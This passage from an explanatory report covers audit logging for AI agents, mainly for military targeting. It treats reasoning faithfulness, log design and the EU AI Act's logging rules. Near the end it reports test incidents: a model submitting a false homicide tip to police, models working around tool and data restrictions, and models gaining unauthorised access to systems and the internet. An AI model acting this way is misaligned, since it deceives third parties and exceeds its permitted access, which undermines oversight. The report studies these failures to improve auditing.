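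Caching can also make the same request produce different results. To save time, servers store some of their calculations for text they have processed and reuse them when the same text comes back. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures the effect on a model that used software tools over many steps, running one request at a time to rule out the effects of batching. Repeated runs without reuse were identical, but with reuse, between 37.4 and 82.5 per cent of the tasks took a different course from the uncached version, depending on how far the engineers had compressed the model. In a related test on school mathematics, reuse did not make errors more common, but it changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The engineers could reproduce a cached run exactly by restoring the contents of the cache, which an ordinary log of requests does not include.

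A log meant for replay therefore has to include the settings, the seed, the type of chip, the software version and whether the server used a cache. If the replay still differs, the stored output remains good evidence of what the analyst read. The engineer can also run the model 200 times and count how many runs state in the present tense that W-17 stores rockets. If 188 do, the fault is typical of this model with these inputs. If only two do, the analyst received an unusual answer, and tests before deployment could easily have missed it.

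### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but it may not show an investigator every reason the model called W-17 a rocket store. Researchers have tested how complete such reasoning is by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint at one of the answers. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint evidently had an effect, so a complete account would mention it.

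In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The worst model mentioned the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases and the best in 89.9 per cent. When the hint exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, the rate across all the models was 53.9 per cent, lower than for most other kinds of hint. The analyst's question about W-17 was roughly this kind of hint, since it assumed that the warehouse held rockets.

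Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that users normally see. By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. An army that stored only the answers would lose many of these acknowledgements.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Questions with planted hints also differ from intelligence files, and the models date from early 2026 or before. The large differences between models suggest that an army should run such a test on the model it uses.

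Researchers disagree about how much the omissions matter. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that incomplete reasoning can still be very informative for people watching for dangerous behaviour. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores the model's proposed action instead of its reasoning. They object that the form of the reasoning varies between suppliers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

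An army that can obtain the reasoning should probably keep it and use it as a source of leads. If the reasoning about W-17 mentions the analyst's wording, an engineer can replace the prompt with a neutral one and see whether the summary changes. The engineer should run the same test even if the reasoning doesn't mention the wording. Al-Refai and colleagues similarly distinguish after-the-fact rationalisations from testable explanations.

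### More steps than anyone can read

The summary of W-17 took one search and one answer. An agent might spend hours on the same file, searching databases, comparing images, writing small programs and passing tasks to other agents. If the agent took 2,000 steps for each target and headquarters processed 100 targets a day, the day's log would have 200,000 entries. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 556 hours, or about 70 people working eight-hour shifts.

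Writing the entries takes little time or storage by comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, so 200,000 steps would take roughly 100 megabytes, not counting large documents. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before the action runs.

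Storing what the model received takes more planning, because the software usually resends the whole history at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the complete prompts total about five million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. A log can store each new piece once, with a hash of the complete prompt.

The history may become too long for the model, and the software then shortens it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the code that does this and the other work between calls to the model, and identifies it as the place where audit evidence is kept or lost. Suppose the agent reads report 3 at step 40, and at step 60 the harness condenses the history, keeping "rockets in W-17" but dropping "August 2021". From then on, nothing in the model's input shows that the observation is old. An investigator can find when the date was dropped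 only if the log contains the text from before and after the harness shortened it.

Separate fields make a long log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide the record of each action into eight fields: the action the model proposed, the safety rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources behind it, the software versions, and the agent that delegated the task. In a simulated incident, they looked for one safety check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct entry. They planted the failure themselves and knew what to look for, so a real investigator might gain less.

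Another approach is to work backwards from the conclusion. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue that making every step visible does not make a log auditable, because the reviewer still has to work out which steps matter. Their software turns the log into a map whose links show, for example, that a step used a document, produced a table or supported a claim. For W-17, a reviewer could click on the claim "stores rockets", follow the link to report 3 and read the date of the observation without opening the other entries.

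A second language model draws most of these links. Kim and colleagues accept that the links may be incomplete or wrong, so they keep the original records available. Their evidence is two worked examples (an analysis of air-quality data and a change to a software library), and they did not measure whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster.

Early attempts to diagnose agent failures automatically have performed poorly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test that used logs of failed tasks on which several agents had worked together. The best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but an army would need to test them on logs with deliberately planted errors before trusting them to choose which entries people read.

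Any search of the log can find only the actions that were recorded, and an agent may be able to query a database without going through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built it.

### Sequence and cause

Ojewale and colleagues caution that a complete trail shows which events happened and in what order, but not that one caused another. In their banking example, investigators can use the trail to find out which model, instructions and approvals were in force when the customer asked about a mortgage. The bank still has to study the conversation and interview staff to find out why the advice was bad.

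The log for W-17 shows that the model received report 3 and then wrote that the warehouse stores rockets. The model might have written this without the report, because the analyst's question already suggested it. An engineer can test this by changing one input at a time. If the claim appears in 188 of 200 runs with the report and in nine of 200 without it, the report almost certainly accounts for the difference. If replacing the analyst's question with a neutral one reduces the 188 to 150, the analyst's wording contributed too.

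The log shows that the commander opened the summary before adding W-17 to the strike list at 14:12, but not whether the summary influenced that decision. A colleague may have mentioned rockets over lunch, or the commander may have settled on the warehouse the day before. Nobody can repeat the commander's decision 200 times to test the summary's effect.

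## The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require the makers of some civil AI systems to build in automatic logging from December 2027, whereas the Brown University design for language model logs is voluntary. The Act excludes military uses, but it lists what the logs must contain for one technology, remote biometric identification, and a military force could use that list as a starting point for its own rules.

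### What Article 12 requires

The logging duty in Article 12 applies only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. A film recommender is in neither group, so the duty does not apply to it.

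The European Commission's *Article 12* states that a high-risk system "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. The article's second paragraph, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, calls for logging events that help people notice that the system may have become dangerous or that someone has substantially modified it, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor its operation.

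A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could log each applicant's score, the model version and the recruiter's decision. Or it could log only faults and version changes, and argue that these are the relevant events. The Pentagon's audit clause leaves engineers a similar choice. But a European regulator can demand a provider's logs and can fine a company that breaks its duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

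Providers of Annex III systems were due to comply with the logging duty from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The duty now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. That is a delay of 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products.

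### Four fields for a face match

Article 12(3) makes four log fields compulsory for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The Act does not require these fields for other high-risk systems, though BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance document, lists them as a minimum for every high-risk system.

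Suppose police search a station camera's recording for a wanted man and the software reports a match. The table compares the log of this search with the log in the invented truck case.

| Compulsory field | Police log | Closest equivalent for the truck | What a target nomination would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | 3 June, 14:02 to 14:09 | Detector 4.2 ran from 05:30 to 07:15 | The time of each detection, nomination and approval |
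| Reference database | National wanted list | Target database and no-strike list | The version of each list, and when somebody last observed the site |
| Input that led to a match | Frame from camera 7 | Frame 88,412 | Detector version, score, threshold and the other sources |
| People who verified the result | Officers E and F | Analyst A and Colonel B | What each person saw and decided, and with what authority |

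At Minab, the second field might have shown whether Maven's recommendation of the school came from the Pentagon's old target database. But the name alone would not have shown that the database's description of the site was more than ten years old.

The third field covers only inputs that produced a match. Suppose the software scans 50,000 faces and reports 20 matches, five of them wrong. A reviewer can learn from the log that a quarter of the matches were false, but cannot calculate how often the software misidentifies a passer-by, because the log omits the total number of faces scanned. It also omits the images that produced no match, so the reviewer cannot find a wanted man the software missed. Leaving them out protects the privacy of everyone else at the station. An army investigating why its detector missed a launcher would also need the frames that produced no match.

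The fourth field depends on Article 14(5), which forbids users to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble suggests that automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. Such an entry could look just like a 20-second approval of a Lavender target. Separate checks should still be better than the shared ones in the flight-simulator experiments.

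Under an older EU law on police data, when an officer consults personal data in an automated system, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time. Article 12(3) of the AI Act does not require logs to record reasons, which an investigator would need to judge an approval like Colonel B's.

### Keeping logs for six months

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same minimum on deployers. Other laws can change the period, particularly data protection law, because the logs may contain people's faces or job applications.

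Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. A developer that, like Anthropic, cannot see any prompts after delivery would have no logs to keep, and the duty would fall on the user. If a cloud company holds the log, the contract may determine who must keep it.

The Act's six-month minimum would have been long enough to save Boeing's factory video, since the door plug came off less than four months after somebody opened it. It would have been too short for Baghuz, where 32 months passed between the strike and the newspaper investigation, and for Minab, where an investigator would want to see a note from 2019. A provider of targeting software could hardly argue that six months suited the software's purpose, but a force that adopted only the minimum could delete its logs before the first serious complaint arrived.

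For most Annex III systems, the Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in it, but the logging duties do not give that person a right to read the logs. The Act does not give the families of people killed in an air strike a right to such an explanation.

### Why the Act excludes military systems

Article 2(3) excludes any AI system placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The European Commission's 2021 proposal limited the exclusion to military purposes, and member state governments pressed for the wider wording.

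The Act's preamble explains why lawmakers excluded military, defence and national security uses. EU treaties leave national security to the member states and treat defence policy separately from ordinary market regulation. Lawmakers also considered public international law the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, they cited operational needs and existing national rules.

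The treaties limit what the EU can impose on an army. International law is a less convincing reason to exclude military systems from logging duties, because the law of armed conflict contains no such duties. The exclusion therefore leaves military logging to national rules, which may contain nothing equivalent to Article 12.

Civil-liberties groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected mainly to the national security exclusion. They feared that a government could describe software for monitoring protesters or migrants as a national security tool, and so exempt both itself and its supplier from the Act. Critics also cite 2020 judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself place a measure outside EU law. Those cases concerned telecoms companies' duties to store or hand over data, so they support regulating a private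 supplier more strongly than they support regulating software that an army writes and runs itself.

The EU could also make a logging function a condition of money from the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The fund already does not finance lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. This condition would cover only the projects the fund pays for, but it would not require the EU to regulate how a national army fights.

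### When soldiers and civilians share a system

The word "exclusively" matters when a system has more than one user. The preamble explains how lawmakers intended the exclusion to apply then.

| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| An army uses a system made only for military purposes | Excluded |
| Border police later use the army's system | The police must make sure that it complies |
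| A company sells one system for both military and police use | The company must make the system comply, but the army's own use is excluded |
| An army uses a system made for civilians | The army's use is excluded |

A company might sell the same image-search tool to a police force and an army. If the tool is high-risk under the Act, the company must build in a logging function for the police, and the army will receive it too unless the company makes a separate military version. The Act does not require the army to turn the function on or keep the logs, but the army could no longer cite the cost of developing it as a reason to have no log.

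Language models are harder to classify because the Act sorts systems by intended use and a general-purpose model has many. Draft Commission guidance, as summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss, covers multi-purpose systems, including language models that customers access through an API. Providers of these systems would have to meet the high-risk duties unless their technical documents, marketing and contracts consistently excluded high-risk uses.

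A supplier could therefore avoid the logging duty by ruling out those uses in writing. If a customer adapted the system to rank job applicants anyway, the customer would take on the provider's duties, including logging.

### The technical standards

Article 12 gives engineers too little detail, and technical standards are supposed to supply the rest. Once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding part of the Act.

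The main international candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers event logging in AI systems. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its contents as common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model. This model is an agreed structure for log entries, which would help an investigator combine logs from several suppliers. The standard is meant to be used with a risk management system, so providers will probably still decide many details from their own risk assessments.

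National standards bodies finished voting on a draft on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24970*. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives the international standard a 2026 date and refers to a final draft of the European version. The European version may take longer to appear, as iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists its publication date as 14 June 2027. That would leave companies that wait for the final text less than six months to change their software before the duty begins for Annex III systems.

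European committees have also been drafting their own standard, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft at the start of 2026.

American work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a standards initiative for agents. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that month, asking for public comment on how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and how anyone could tie an action to a person's authorisation. NIST did not impose any duties. Tying actions to authorisation is especially difficult for armed forces, since a commander who tells an agent to "review the northern sector" has not necessarily authorised every target nomination that follows.

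### A false police tip, found after 72 days

Logs help find a problem only when someone searches them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the website had not given a description.

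Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It could then compare the model's actions with the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but says this view may change. The records showed what the model submitted, but the model's purpose is still open to interpretation.

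According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police also had a record of the tip, which they found in their website's files after Anthropic contacted them. It was marked as spam and had never been forwarded to investigators. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, and the text read like a message from a person. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives could have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

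An agent with access to an intelligence database could cause a similar problem. If it invented a sighting, the entry might look like an independent second source for a target unless it was labelled as written by software.

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that they heard about it on 7 October, while Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. By the police's date, detection took 72 days and notification took another nine. Anthropic attributes the time between discovery and notification to its technical review.

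The AI Act would have done little to shorten the 72 days, even if it had covered the test. Providers must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but this tip probably would not count as serious. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, but sets no deadline for noticing an error in a log. A 72-day delay would be far too long in a military campaign. At about 340 targets a day, the average rate in the first weeks of the Iran war, a force could attack about 24,500 targets before anyone found the error.

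The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, or worked around restrictions on data and on a tool it was using. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but its assessment covers only the cases it has identified so far.

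Earlier reviews suggest why such cases are hard to find. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the organisations had not detected the activity themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet.

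People cannot read that many transcripts, and even a very accurate filter would leave them a lot of work. If software wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000, staff would have to examine about 48,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, this would take 8,000 hours, which is more than a year's work for four people.

A transcript can also mislead a reviewer. In the four internet cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A reviewer who trusted those instructions could have mistaken real actions for simulated ones. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need network traffic records as well as the transcript.

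A check before an action can prevent harm that a later search would only find. For instance, Anthropic could have required approval for every form before the model sent it. A rule requiring approval only for forms sent to official ".gov" websites would have missed the tip, because the police site's address ends in ".com".

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the reported cases in tests. The logs were valuable here because they supplied realistic test cases. But the engineers knew those cases in advance, so the result gives much less assurance about behaviour they have not discovered.

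Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but called for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny. The Philadelphia police could confirm the tip because their website had kept a copy. They have no right to search Anthropic's logs for messages that another police force may have received and deleted.
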